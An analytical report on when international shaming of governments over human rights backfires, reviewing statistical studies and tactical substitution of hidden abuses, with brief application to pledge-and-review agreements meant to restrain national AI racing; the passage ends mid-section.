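# When international criticism of governments backfires: defiance, worsened conduct, and what this means for criticism of AI racing

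## What international shaming is, and what counts as a backlash

In the study of international relations, shaming is public criticism of a government's conduct by outsiders who want that conduct to change. Campaigners often call it "naming and shaming". Most research on it concerns human rights, but critics also use it in disputes over whaling, weapons programmes and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The target government sometimes gives way, often carries on as before, and sometimes does more of what its critics objected to. Scholars call this last response a backlash.

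Uganda is the usual example. A bill against homosexuality was introduced there in 2009, and some versions included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and donor countries suspended aid. The political scientist Rochelle Terman writes in an essay for Public Seminar that the condemnation turned the bill into a symbol of national sovereignty, and politicians found that they could win support by championing it. By her account, President Yoweri Museveni had wanted a more moderate way out. He signed the act very publicly to show that he had defended the country against interference, according to Aloisi (2024), a review of Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. Terman also told UChicago News that some observers reported a spike in abuses of gay and transgender people after Western criticism of Uganda and Nigeria in 2014. The order of events is fairly clear, but it is much harder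 to establish whether the criticism caused the later events, and much of the scholarly dispute about shaming is over that question.

### Who shames governments

Other governments do much of this shaming. In *The shamer's dilemma*, Conley Tyler (2026) counts 22 press releases that Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, put out in 2025 condemning human rights violations. A state's criticism carries weight because the state can follow it up by withholding security cooperation, trade or prestige. States also criticise for reasons unrelated to changing the target's conduct, such as pleasing their own voters or damaging a rival's standing. So a government may keep up criticism that it knows does no good, or even does harm.

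The United Nations criticises governments in two main ways. Its Human Rights Council passes resolutions against particular countries, as it did in October 2007 over the beating and killing of demonstrators in Myanmar. It also runs the Universal Periodic Review, in which every member state is reviewed in turn. According to *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt, 2025), delegates from the state under review spend three and a half hours answering questions and criticism from other states, and an outcome report records each recommendation and whether the state accepted it. The next review starts from that report. Between April 2008 and November 2016, states made 57,966 recommendations to one another in 387 reviews, or about 150 per review.

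Campaign groups and the press have no aid to cut and no votes in the UN, but they can gather information and present it to people who do have leverage. Canadian Lawyer reports that Kenneth Roth, who ran Human Rights Watch, held that the best public to reach is the one in the country where the abuse is taking place, and that foreign publics matter when their countries trade with the target or give it aid. Campaign groups and the press give abuses uneven attention. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008) notes that eleven countries received the worst possible score for political terror (killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment) in 2000, but only three of them were among the ten countries on which Amnesty International campaigned hardest that year. Britain and the United States were also among the ten.

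Scholars disagree about how harsh criticism has to be before it counts as shaming. The broad definition above includes even a dry UN recommendation. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, reserves the word for emotionally charged criticism that humiliates people and attacks who they are as well as what they did. His scale runs from factual reporting, constructive advice and numerical rankings, through pointed criticism of policy and the naming of legal violations, to shaming. He read the ten most recent Human Rights Watch reports in March 2019 and judged that criticism of the government amounted to shaming in six to eight of them. By his strictest standard, which requires an attack on something central to a group's identity, three arguably qualified and two more possibly did. A scholar who counts only denunciation will probably find more backlash than one who counts every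 critical report, and both findings may be correct because they measure different things.

### Why critics expect it to work

Campaign groups first get an abuse onto the international agenda. According to researchers writing for openDemocracy, they then help domestic groups in their struggle and push other states and international organisations to join in, though this works only under the right conditions. Citizens who learn what their government has done may demand a change. Reformers who had been making the same complaint for years can now point to an outside authority that agrees with them. The government also stands to lose money and reputation, and OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* describes such campaigns as trying to impose both losses. Officials may also mind personally, since a bad report reflects on their competence.

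*International rankings and public opinion* (Efrat and Yair, 2022) draws on earlier research for an example of the whole sequence in Thailand. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, blacklisted the country for weak controls. Thai bankers' and industry associations then demanded new laws, and the government passed them. The listing gave powerful people in Thailand a reason to want reform, without anyone having to persuade ministers that money laundering was wrong.

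Silence can also do harm. Keen (2025), reviewing *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, recalls that Western governments were reluctant to criticise Sudan during its famine of the late 1980s, with very damaging results, and that public exposure eventually helped to end the famine. He adds that Sudan afterwards moved away from the West, which has never regained the leverage it lost there.

The standard account depends on people in the target country blaming their government, not the critic, when they hear the criticism. Snyder and Terman both doubt this, because people tend to hear an attack on their government as an attack on their nation. Criticism can also lead to harm even if citizens side entirely with the critic, as campaigners hope. Hafner-Burton points out that foreign publicity can embolden a domestic opposition, and that a ruler who feels threatened may crush that opposition before it grows.

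### Four responses, and two places to look for a backlash

Terman sorts governments' responses into compliance, deflection and defiance, where defiance can include an increase in violations. Classifying words and conduct separately, which gives four outcomes, is more useful because a government can denounce its critics and quietly do what they ask.

- Compliance is a change of conduct in the direction the critic asked for. In 2001 the US State Department published its first ranking of countries by their efforts against human trafficking and put Israel in the bottom tier. Israeli officials took alarm and stepped up their efforts considerably, according to Efrat and Yair.
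- Indifference means that the government neither changes its conduct nor makes a show of refusing.
- Defiance in words only is an open refusal, which the government presents as resistance to the critic, while its conduct stays where it was. Typically the government calls the critic a hypocrite or an imperialist.
- Worsened conduct means more of what the critic objected to, or a harsher version of it.

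Episodes don't always fit into a single category. After the murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Saudi Arabia threatened to retaliate economically against American criticism, which looks like defiance. Terman also credits that criticism with the later release of some political dissidents, which looks like partial compliance. Anyone who judged the case by the speeches alone would have misclassified it.

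In this report, a backlash occurs when criticism causes conduct or opinion to move away from what the critic asked for. Defiant words are therefore not a backlash unless conduct or opinion also changes. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, instead use "backlash" for a public and often angry reaction in society, and distinguish it from a government's calculated decision to offset an improvement in one area with abuses in another. Scholars can disagree about how common backlash is because they are counting different things.

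Under this definition, a backlash can appear in the government's conduct or in public opinion, and neither guarantees the other. Efrat and Yair ran an experiment with 1,135 Israelis after the US State Department moved Israel from the top tier to the middle tier of its human trafficking ranking in 2021. Some respondents read about the real demotion, which made little difference to their views. Others read a false report that Israel had fallen to the bottom tier, and their support for greater efforts against trafficking was 9 percentage points lower than among people who saw no ranking. Yet a real bottom ranking had spurred Israeli officials to act in 2001. The comparison is loose, because nobody ran the experiment in 2001 and officials did not face a bottom ranking in 2021. One plausible reason for the difference is that a minister, unlike an ordinary citizen, may lose influence or a job over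 a bad ranking.

Foreign criticism can also worsen a government's conduct without making the public angrier at the critics. Hafner-Burton mentions the Zimbabwean election of 2008, when Robert Mugabe's followers beat and tortured the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, and persecuted his supporters until he withdrew. If foreign publicity contributed to the violence, it presumably did so by making the opposition more dangerous to Mugabe.

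Some of the harm may fall on people who were neither the critic nor the target. In 2002 a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery, and the international campaign that followed spread inaccurate information about the case. Aloisi recounts that Nigerians accused local activists of helping foreigners stigmatise the country, and that reprisals led the activists to ask for the international pressure to stop. A researcher who looked only at whether the state carried out the sentence would miss this harm to the activists.

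### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose a government commits 10 abuses in the year before foreign criticism and 14 in the year after. That looks like a backlash. But suppose also that the government was already planning a crackdown, and that without the criticism it would have committed 16. Then the criticism prevented two abuses, although abuses rose by four. The relevant comparison is between what happened and what would have happened without the criticism, which researchers call the counterfactual. The same visible record fits quite different stories:

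| Abuses before | Abuses after | Abuses if nobody had criticised | Effect of the criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 16 | 2 fewer: it helped |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | none |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 4 more: a backlash |

Nobody can observe the third column. Guessing it from the first, by assuming that things would have stayed at 10, is especially unreliable here because critics tend to speak up when a government is behaving badly or is about to. Criticism and worsening conduct will then occur together even if the criticism has no effect. Strezhnev and colleagues complain that researchers too rarely ask whether the states in question "were going to misbehave anyway". They compare this with an older objection to research on treaties, that states which sign a treaty and then behave well might have behaved well without it. They want claims that criticism does harm to meet the same burden of proof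 as claims that it does good, and that seems right.

It is also unclear whether arrests of gay and transgender activists in Equatorial Guinea were a backlash against the country's Universal Periodic Review (UPR). Schmidt cites them as a response to the review, but his source, a US State Department document of July 2019, has a title that ends with a question, "Reaction to UPR?"

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries with similar records, wealth and wars, but critics know things about a country that no dataset contains. Random assignment works better. The Human Rights Council drew lots to decide when each state would be reviewed, so the early states were not picked for behaving worse, and Schmidt can compare them fairly with states still waiting. Across a wide range of measures, he finds no sign that review worsens respect for human rights. This is good evidence about a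 routine procedure that every state goes through, but much weaker evidence about denunciation by an enemy, which is not randomly assigned.

Public opinion is easier to study than government conduct, because experimenters can show criticism to a randomly chosen group of citizens. The cleanest evidence of backlash therefore comes from surveys, although governments' conduct matters most.

### Agreements that rely on criticism

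Under pledge-and-review, states set their own commitments and others publicly assess whether they have kept them. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change works roughly like this, and the Universal Periodic Review is similar. Such agreements are attractive because governments will sign them. The agreements seldom include a court or a penalty, so when a state falls short, the others are mostly limited to criticizing it in public.

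Governments that wanted to restrain AI racing (a state speeding up AI development, or loosening safeguards on it, to beat a rival) might well settle for an agreement enforced by public criticism, since binding inspection would require far more of them. The agreement would be worth having if criticism produced even grudging, partial compliance, and would have no effect if states ignored the criticism. If criticism produced a backlash, each attempt to enforce the agreement would lead the state that had broken it to race harder, and the critic would quite often be the rival it was racing against.

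Findings about human rights may not fully apply to AI. A torture victim has relatives, lawyers and sometimes a political party to take up the complaint, and the standard account of shaming relies heavily on such people. A government that quietly drops a safety test for an AI system has wronged nobody in particular, so foreign critics might find few allies at home. Schmidt also found that states under review prosecuted more of their own officials, a visible step, but set up fewer truth commissions, which he interprets as an effort to keep damaging evidence from coming out. Reviewers of AI pledges would have to expect the same mix of visible action and concealment, and outsiders can see much less of AI development to begin with.

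## Repression after public criticism: the statistical record

In 2008 Hafner-Burton published what she called the first global statistical analysis of whether governments treat people better after international criticism, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Criticised governments often continued to kill and torture, and sometimes did so more, while their respect for political rights sometimes improved. The article is weak evidence that criticism backfires, because the effect it reports is small and somewhat uncertain, and several later studies found that criticism helped.

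### What Hafner-Burton counted

She measured criticism from three sources. For campaign groups, she counted the press releases and background reports that Amnesty International published on a country each year. Iran's count for 2000 is nineteen, from eight press releases and eleven background reports. For the press, she averaged the number of articles about human rights in the country that appeared in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*. For the United Nations, she recorded whether the Commission on Human Rights, the forerunner of today's Human Rights Council, had passed a resolution condemning the country. She also built an index, from 0 to 3, of how many of these sources had criticised the country. She expected changes in conduct to follow broad criticism most often, because criticism from a single source is more likely to reflect that source's own politics.

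She measured repression on two scales. The political terror scale runs from 0 to 8 and is based on the US State Department's annual human rights reports. Killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment each score 0, 1 or 2, so a one-point rise means that one of the four has worsened by a step. The scale for abuse of political rights runs from 0 to 6 and comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates how free countries are. It includes unfair elections and limits on opposition parties.

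She then ran regressions, which estimate how much one thing changes with another when other measured factors stay the same. Each regression predicted a country's repression from the previous year's criticism, controlling for its earlier repression, wealth, population, wars and form of government, and for whether it had ratified the UN treaties on torture and on civil and political rights. Earlier repression is the most important control because Amnesty writes a lot about brutal governments. Including it let her test whether a criticised government was more repressive than its own recent record would predict.

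### What followed the criticism

Each one-unit rise in Amnesty's attention predicted a terror score 0.015 points higher the next year. Attention is measured as a logarithm, so going from two documents to four counts for roughly as much as going from twenty to forty. If there were no relationship, chance would produce an estimate that far from zero less than one time in a hundred.

The estimates for the other sources (the news magazines, the UN and the combined index) were also positive but weaker, and none was statistically significant. The estimate for the index was 0.055, with a t-statistic of 1.23, below the roughly 2 that researchers usually require for significance. The estimates for political rights were all zero or slightly negative, which would mean fewer abuses, but none was significant.

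Hafner-Burton also looked at the four kinds of terror separately. For each additional source that criticised a country, torture rose by 0.047 and disappearances by 0.029 on scales of 0 to 2, and both results were statistically significant. A country that all three sources criticised would therefore score about 0.14 higher on torture the next year than a similar country that none of them criticised. A statistical method better suited to three-step scales also showed a rise in killings, with borderline significance.

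She also found that terror was still higher five years after the criticism, by a statistically significant 0.206. The three-year estimate was 0.163, but the article prints its p-value as 0.80, which would make the estimate worthless as evidence. This may be a misprint for 0.080, since she cites the result as an example of terror rising. After ten years the estimate was still positive but no longer significant. Abuses of political rights, however, were about 0.07 lower after three years and after five.

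Hafner-Burton offers more than one explanation for this mixture. Some governments may deliberately offset one improvement with another abuse. Others may lack control, so violence after criticism is not always the government's response to it. A president can hold an election or pass a law more easily than restrain unsupervised police officers and prison guards. In Nigeria, Olusegun Obasanjo became president after years of military rule and international condemnation. He opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior officers. Within a few months, almost 1,000 people had died, mainly in ethnic and local fighting that his government could not stop.

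### How large the effect is

The article does not translate the Amnesty coefficient into practical terms, but its tables contain what is needed. On the logarithmic scale, Amnesty's attention runs from −2.303 to 4.345, a distance of about 6.65. So moving from the least attention in the data to the most has the following effect on the terror score:

- In the first year, terror rises by 0.015 × 6.65, or about 0.10 points.
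- If the attention continues indefinitely, the effect builds up, because each year's terror partly carries over into later years. The scores of the three preceding years have weights of 0.414, 0.170 and 0.188, which add up to 0.772. Dividing 0.10 by what is left, 0.228, gives about 0.44 points.

That compares the two extremes in the data, a country that Amnesty ignores and one that it criticises as heavily as any, year after year. On a scale of 0 to 8, the difference is less than half the step between some torture and a lot of torture, with the other three abuses unchanged. In the same regression, a civil war added 0.29 points in the first year and democracy subtracted 0.24. The standard error implies a first-year effect of maximum attention between 0.02 and 0.17 points.

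Even taken at face value, the coefficient does not suggest that campaigners' criticism generally sets off waves of repression. But a small average effect can hide a severe backlash in a few countries, and it still matters to the people whom the police torture as a result.

### Studies that found improvement

In *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), Murdie and Davis used Reuters news reports from 1992 to 2004 to track public criticism of governments in roughly 130 states by more than 400 human rights organisations. Criticism by these organisations alone brought no improvement. Killing, torture and similar abuses declined when the target country also had many human rights organisations of its own, or when other states, international bodies or individuals abroad put pressure on the government too. The effect was stronger when both were present. Murdie and Davis add, in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and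 blaming*, that pressure from other outsiders mattered most, and that with enough of it human rights were likely to improve even where no domestic organisations existed.

This is hard to reconcile with Hafner-Burton's combined index. A country with a score of 3 was criticized by Amnesty, the Western press and the UN at once, which resembles the joint pressure that Murdie and Davis found effective. Yet her estimate for terror was positive. The two studies cover different years and record criticism differently. It may also matter that an article in *The Economist* does a government much less harm than a complaint from a state that gives it aid or buys its exports.

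The form of government may matter too. Hendrix and Wong (2012), in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, measured criticism using Western press reports and Amnesty's appeals on behalf of individuals. After criticism, human rights improved in autocracies but stayed the same or got worse in democracies and in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features. This seems surprising, since voters can punish a government more easily than a dictator's subjects can. They argue that a country with opposition parties and a fairly free press already has its own sources of information about abuses, so foreign criticism adds little, while in an autocracy it may be the only such information available.

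Hafner-Burton had concluded that there was little or no difference between democracies and other countries. Her estimate is in the same direction as Hendrix and Wong's, with terror rising by an extra 0.124 per source of criticism in democracies, but it is not statistically significant.

Other researchers looked only at killing. DeMeritt (2012), in *International Organizations and Government Killing*, studied the same three kinds of critic (campaign groups, the news media and the UN) but only "one-sided" killing, in which a government kills people who are not fighting back. Gruffydd-Jones (2021), in *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners*, cites her article among those finding that criticism can improve a country's record in the following year. Krain (2012) asked whether criticism makes genocides and mass political killings less severe once they have begun. Schoner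 (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, cites him for the view that it can, because perpetrators have an interest in reducing the killing to divert attention and save their reputation.

In Hafner-Burton's data, criticism in Amnesty's reports and press releases predicted more terror. Later work by Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman (2020), which uses essentially the same measure of criticism, qualifies this finding. Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities* reports that Amnesty's criticism was associated with less severe killing when the victims were political opponents, but not when the killers were targeting an ethnic group.

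### Do critics pick governments that are already getting worse?

Critics often speak up because a government is about to become more repressive, and controlling for its earlier terror scores cannot correct for that. Suppose Amnesty's researchers hear in March that a government is building new detention centres. They publish more about the country that year, and its terror score rises the following year, but the earlier scores do not reflect the detention centres.

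The bias can also make criticism look more effective than it is. If campaigners are loudest when abuses peak, abuses will tend to fall afterwards, and the campaign will seem to have worked. This is a particular worry for studies of mass killing, because killing already at its peak has little room to increase.

The volume of criticism also does not track the severity of abuse very closely. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, a dissertation based on nearly 40,000 reports by more than 90 human rights organisations, distinguishes groups that engage governments directly from those that work indirectly. The indirect groups learn most about countries with strong civil societies, so they tend to over-report on states with good records and under-report on states with bad ones. The direct groups concentrate on the worst places but are less likely to criticise harshly. The number of reports on a country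 therefore partly reflects how easy it is to study.

Hafner-Burton tried to deal with selection in one test by comparing each country only with itself in other years, which removed the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a long tradition of police brutality. She used 40 countries with complete data from 1984 to 2000 and estimated each region separately. Before this adjustment, terror rose significantly after criticism in the Americas, Asia and the Middle East. Afterwards, using her corrected standard errors, only the rise in the Americas was still significant, and the Middle Eastern estimate fell from 0.223 to −0.045. The improvements in political rights in several regions also disappeared. The test is weak because 40 countries spread over six regions leave few cases in each. Still, one would expect a general backlash to remain significant in more than one region.

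She also used instrumental variables, which affect how much criticism a country receives but have no other influence on how repressive it is. If criticism that varies for such a reason is still associated with more terror, the association cannot be explained by worsening governments attracting more criticism. In her analysis of terror, the instruments were the size of the country's armed forces and the share of UN General Assembly votes it did not cast.

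This method works only if the instruments predict criticism well, and these did not. The usual check, the first-stage F statistic, was 6.78 in the terror model, below even the most lenient of the published thresholds she quotes, which run from 7.25 to 19.93. Instruments this weak bias the estimate towards the ordinary regression it was supposed to correct, and she warns readers to treat the terror results with particular caution. She nevertheless describes widely criticised countries as "statistically more likely" to use terror afterwards, although the estimate, 0.166, has a t-statistic of only 0.60. Army size is also a questionable instrument, because soldiers carry out repression and a large army could affect terror directly. The instruments for political rights were much stronger, with an F of 21.5, and that model showed a borderline significant fall in abuses.

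### More terror, or better reporting of it?

Criticism can also raise a country's terror score without changing how its government behaves. The scores come from State Department reports, whose writers presumably read the newspapers and Amnesty's publications. If a campaign exposes a network of secret prisons, the next year's report will probably mention them and the country's score will rise, even if its police behave as they did before. Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink, and separately Christopher Fariss, have warned that better monitoring makes abuses look more frequent.

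Hafner-Burton's results are consistent with scrutiny uncovering more of the abuse that governments hide. Recorded torture and disappearances, which are usually hidden, clearly rose, but abuses of political rights, many of which happen in the open, did not. A real backlash could produce the same pattern if governments gave way on elections but treated detained opponents more brutally. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. They may also understate abuse, since a government under scrutiny has more reason to conceal what it does.

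She repeated the analysis with a different terror scale and got similar results. But that scale comes from Amnesty's annual reports, so Amnesty supplied both the measure of abuse and part of the criticism. Both scales also depend on what monitors discover, so they could easily share the same error.

Fariss's remedy is a "latent" measure, which uses several imperfect indicators to estimate how far governments respect people's physical safety, since nobody observes this directly. The measure allows for monitors becoming stricter over time. It is still an estimate, but researchers who use it are less likely to mistake a more thorough report for a more brutal government.

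### Following individual prisoners

Gruffydd-Jones studied individual political prisoners in China from 1994 to 2017 instead of using yearly scores. He compared prisoners whose cases had appeared in the *New York Times* or in publications by Amnesty or the State Department with those whose cases had not. Whether a prisoner was released is a matter of fact, so closer monitoring is much less likely to distort it.

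Foreign publicity made prisoners who had not yet been sentenced over 70 percent more likely to be released. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 would have been released anyway, publicity would raise the number to about 17. After sentencing, publicity made no difference, and in recent years it may have lowered the chance of early release. The authorities were also more likely to free people awaiting trial around the time of high-profile meetings with the United States, but not people already sentenced.

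His explanation is that local security forces detain many people for reasons of their own, and the central leadership in Beijing may not see them as much of a threat. It therefore loses little by releasing one of them. In his view, even a powerful authoritarian government will change a particular practice under foreign pressure, as long as the change does not endanger its hold on power.

Gruffydd-Jones finds that international pressure brings no general benefit to prisoners already serving a sentence. Famous releases give a misleading picture. In September 1993 China freed Wei Jingsheng, its best-known dissident, six months before his sentence was due to end and nine days before the decision on who would host the 2000 Olympics. Many people took his release as proof that pressure works. Liu Xiaobo, by contrast, was not freed after winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and he died in custody in 2017.

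The comparison has weaknesses too. Journalists probably prefer prominent dissidents, whom the Communist Party has most reason to keep locked up, and that would make publicity look less useful than it is. Prisoners with determined families or good lawyers may attract more coverage and also have a better chance of release without it. *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy* notes that researchers concentrate on public criticism because they cannot observe private talks between officials. If American diplomats quietly bargained for the same prisoners whom the State Department named in public, some of the apparent effect of publicity is due to the bargaining. To address selection, the study compares the release rates of twenty women for whom the US government ran a public campaign with those of similar women, including others on a longer list from the same campaign. These women should be more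 alike than a celebrated dissident and an unknown one.

China may also no longer respond to foreign pressure as it once did. Inkstick's *Protest Projection Part II*, which discusses Gruffydd-Jones's article, reports that every form of foreign pressure has lost effect over time. Brown (2026), in *Political Prisoners in the People's Republic of China*, considers the existing research very limited and tests it through 14 interviews with Chinese dissidents and specialists in human rights and Chinese law.

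### Rulings that governments cannot time

Schoner looked for criticism whose timing is unrelated to what the government is doing, and used rulings by the UN Human Rights Committee. This panel of independent experts considers individuals' complaints against states that have agreed to the procedure. Its rulings are not binding. They come four years after the complaint on average, but the delay varies so much that a government cannot reliably predict when an adverse ruling will appear. A crackdown that was coming anyway is therefore no more likely to follow a ruling than to precede it, which cannot be assumed of Amnesty's reports.

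Her sample is 56 repressive states, and she measures their conduct with Fariss's latent scale. Respect for people's physical safety improved immediately after the Committee found a violation, but not when victims merely filed complaints or when the Committee found no violation. The gains were short-lived and came from cases in which a civil society organisation had represented the victim. Such organisations publicise the rulings at home and abroad, so this result fits Murdie and Davis's finding that foreign criticism needs support from others to be effective.

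The study is a working paper, and its sample is unusual. All 56 states had volunteered to accept complaints, and a state leaves the sample once its record has been good for three years in a row. A government's general record can also improve without the government obeying the ruling. According to a 2021 Al Jazeera article that Schoner quotes, the Committee had issued 44 decisions on Algerian cases and Algeria had implemented none of them.

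### Where the balance lies

Gruffydd-Jones describes a consensus in this research that criticism can improve a country's overall record in the following year, but Schoner calls the findings mixed. So does the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming*, a review of 23 studies. Only two of those studies deal directly with mass atrocities, and the rest cover related outcomes such as killings of civilians and other human rights violations. When the museum updated its wider review of ways to prevent atrocities in 2023, most of the new studies were about peacekeeping and mediation. According to *What does recent research say about the effectiveness of atrocity prevention*, naming and shaming had received relatively little attention.

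Counting the studies on each side is not very useful because their designs differ so much in quality. The main evidence that criticism makes governments more repressive on average comes from regressions in which critics chose their targets and the scores depended on monitoring, and even there the effect is small. Where critics did not control the timing, Schmidt found no worsening after the UN's periodic reviews, and Schoner found brief improvement. The evidence therefore leans against a general backlash in government conduct. It only weakly supports a general benefit, because the improvements were short-lived or depended on other pressure, on organisations inside the country or on how much the government would lose by conceding.

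Backlash may still occur in particular circumstances. Hafner-Burton thinks it is most likely when elections or armed opposition already threaten a ruler's hold on power, and Hendrix and Wong's results suggest it is more likely in democracies and hybrid regimes. Schmidt and Schoner report averages, which cannot rule out either possibility, and neither studied open denunciation by a rival government.

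## Replacing visible abuses with hidden ones

In tactical substitution, a government criticised for one abuse commits less of it and more of another that outsiders find harder to see. For example, a government criticised abroad for jailing its opponents might free some of them and have others abducted. Its overall repression score may barely change, even though the criticism has changed what happens to people. Tactical substitution is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

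### A choice between methods

A ruler who wants to keep power needs a certain amount of control over opponents and has several ways to get it. When foreign critics publicise one method, using it puts aid, trade or reputation at risk, so the ruler relies more on the others. A government criticised for AI racing might similarly move the work into secret laboratories.

The following example is purely illustrative, and its costs are invented. A government can jail opponents openly or make them disappear, meaning its agents seize people and then deny holding them. Each method gets more expensive with use, because prisons fill up and reliable secret squads are scarce. The first prisoner costs 1 unit, the second 2, and so on, while the first disappearance costs 4 units, the second 8, and so on. The cheapest way to silence 100 people is to jail 80 and make 20 disappear, because the 80th prisoner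 and the 20th disappearance each cost 80 units.

Foreign critics now campaign about political prisoners, so the government loses an extra 50 units of aid and reputation for each person it jails. To silence 100 people with the smallest loss, it now jails 70 and makes 30 disappear. The number of victims is the same, but ten people who would have been held in a known prison have disappeared.

That result depends on assuming that the government must silence exactly 100 people. Suppose instead that silencing an opponent is worth 80 units to it, and that it leaves alone anyone whose silencing would harm it by more than that. Before the campaign it still jails 80 people and makes 20 disappear. Afterwards it jails only 30, and disappearances stay at 20 because neither the harm they do the government nor their usefulness to it has changed.

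| Illustrative case | Jailed openly | Disappeared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any criticism | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Criticism of jailing, government must silence 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Criticism of jailing, each opponent silenced is worth 80 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Equal criticism of both methods, government must silence 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

So substitution is most likely when a ruler can't risk losing control. The case in the third row looks more like that of the Chinese detainees in Gruffydd-Jones's study, whom foreign publicity helped free because Beijing did not see them as much of a threat.

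Strezhnev and colleagues object that repressive governments have probably already chosen the most efficient methods, and so can't easily switch. The government in the example had already chosen the cheapest mix, but a change in prices still gave it a reason to switch. After the criticism, the old mix would cost 8,080 units and the new one costs 7,845, a saving of only about 3 percent, so a government without trained secret squads might not bother.

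### Elections as the concession

Hafner-Burton describes a somewhat different exchange. Leaders make a visible concession to satisfy their critics, such as holding an election or passing a law, then use terror to make sure they don't lose power because of the reform. The terror may or may not be hidden.

Her main example is Nigeria under General Sani Abacha, who seized power in November 1993, a few months after Moshood Abiola won a presidential election, and imprisoned Abiola. In 1995, despite American and European pressure, his government hanged the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against the damage oil companies were doing in the Niger Delta. Human rights groups published dozens of reports, *Newsweek* called Abacha "Africa's No. 1 outlaw dictator", and the UN General Assembly repeatedly asked him to free political prisoners. Abacha answered with a video and a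 book called *Not in Our Character*, which blamed foreign propaganda for Nigeria's bad image. His government also organised supposedly spontaneous rallies, held local elections and made a few small improvements to political rights, while terrorising citizens to keep them away from the polls.

Voter intimidation is the strongest part of the example, because without an election there would have been no voters to intimidate. Much of the other violence fits less well. Abacha was jailing and killing opponents before he made any concessions, and by Hafner-Burton's own account such abuses brought him to power and kept him there. The hangings were highly visible. In 1998 his forces shot demonstrators while Nigerians were watching television coverage of President Suharto's fall in Indonesia. *The Economist*, which she cites, thought that news of democracy movements abroad had encouraged the protests.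 That is an effect of foreign publicity, but not of criticism of Nigeria.

She sees the same pattern in Pinochet's Chile and in Zimbabwe. By her account, Mugabe held elections partly because of international pressure, and his followers then attacked the opposition.

### When the UN names a particular abuse

Courtenay Conrad and Jacqueline DeMeritt studied criticism of specific abuses, which is closer to the argument that governments replace a criticised abuse with another. According to Strezhnev and colleagues' summary, their 2014 study found that political rights deteriorated when the UN criticised a country for torture. Hafner-Burton found the reverse, with political rights improving and terror getting worse.

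Substitution could explain either result, since a ruler might give up torture and ban opposition parties, or allow the parties and torture their members. An explanation that fits both outcomes equally well isn't very useful. The argument that criticism deters the abuse it names is more useful, because it predicts that this abuse will fall while others rise. Hafner-Burton's measures can't test this prediction, because they count criticism of human rights abuses in general.

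Conrad and DeMeritt tested for this substitution in later work. They recorded which physical abuses (killing, torture, disappearance or political imprisonment) the UN Human Rights Council and its predecessor had criticised in each country. Criticism of one abuse was associated with a fall in that abuse and a rise in others. They chose UN criticism partly to keep this measure separate from their abuse scores, which draw on State Department and Amnesty International reports.

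This is the most direct statistical evidence for substitution, but it has weaknesses. The UN named a single abuse in only 17 percent of the country-years in which it criticized physical abuses. In the rest it named several together, which makes it harder to tell which method the criticism had discouraged and which the government might have turned to instead. The two researchers also hesitate to call their results causal.

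They also argue that the UN's choice of targets should make their finding harder to detect, because the UN tends to criticise governments with worsening records, and those are the least likely to change. That is reasonable for the fall in the abuse the UN named, but not for the rise in other abuses, which would probably have happened anyway as those governments got worse.

The scales may also create some of the pattern. Each has only three levels, and a country that the UN singles out for torture may well have the worst torture score already. That score can then only stay the same or improve, while the other three scores may still have room to get worse.

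### Torture without marks and killings without bodies

Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007) is the best-known historical work on this subject. According to Strezhnev and colleagues, it argues that high-quality monitoring led torturers to invent stealthier methods, "even (or especially) in democracies". Forced standing and sleep deprivation leave far fewer marks that a prisoner could show to a doctor, a journalist or a judge, who are freer to act in a democracy.

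They think Rejali comes closer to saying that monitoring failed than that it did net harm. A police force that beats fewer prisoners but deprives more of sleep is still torturing them, so the monitors have achieved little. If the police start killing prisoners instead, the monitors may have made things worse.

Strezhnev and colleagues cite an example of simple displacement from Ghana, where a randomised field experiment by Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln (2012) found that sending out domestic election observers shifted excess voter registration to areas that nobody was monitoring. This is good evidence that people move misconduct away from scrutiny. But foreign criticism of a government can't be assigned at random, and registering extra voters in the next district is much easier than setting up a secret detention system.

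Caroline Payne and Rodwan Abouharb studied the shift to disappearances in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* (2015). Abouharb's summary in The Conversation, *Forced disappearances are on the rise*, reports that governments belonging to this UN treaty were more likely than others to switch from openly killing opponents to making them disappear. He argues that joining the treaty brings closer scrutiny, which makes open killings a liability. Without a body or a witness, the government can deny involvement and point to its improved record on killings.

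This evidence is about joining a treaty, which is different from being shamed. Governments also choose whether to join, and one that plans to hide its killings has a reason to want the better reputation that membership brings. Abouharb mentions reports of disappearances in Bangladesh, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan, but most countries have ratified the treaty, so we learn little from examples of members that use disappearances. He also notes that the number of countries with 50 or more disappearances a year rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015. The increase is worrying, but it isn't evidence that scrutiny was the cause.

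### A stricter test

Strezhnev and colleagues call this kind of substitution "counteraction" and point out that it requires two effects in sequence. The criticism or treaty must improve the right it targets, and that improvement must then lead the government to commit more of some other abuse. Most earlier researchers estimated the effect on each right separately, found that one improved and the other worsened, and inferred that the government had substituted one abuse for another.

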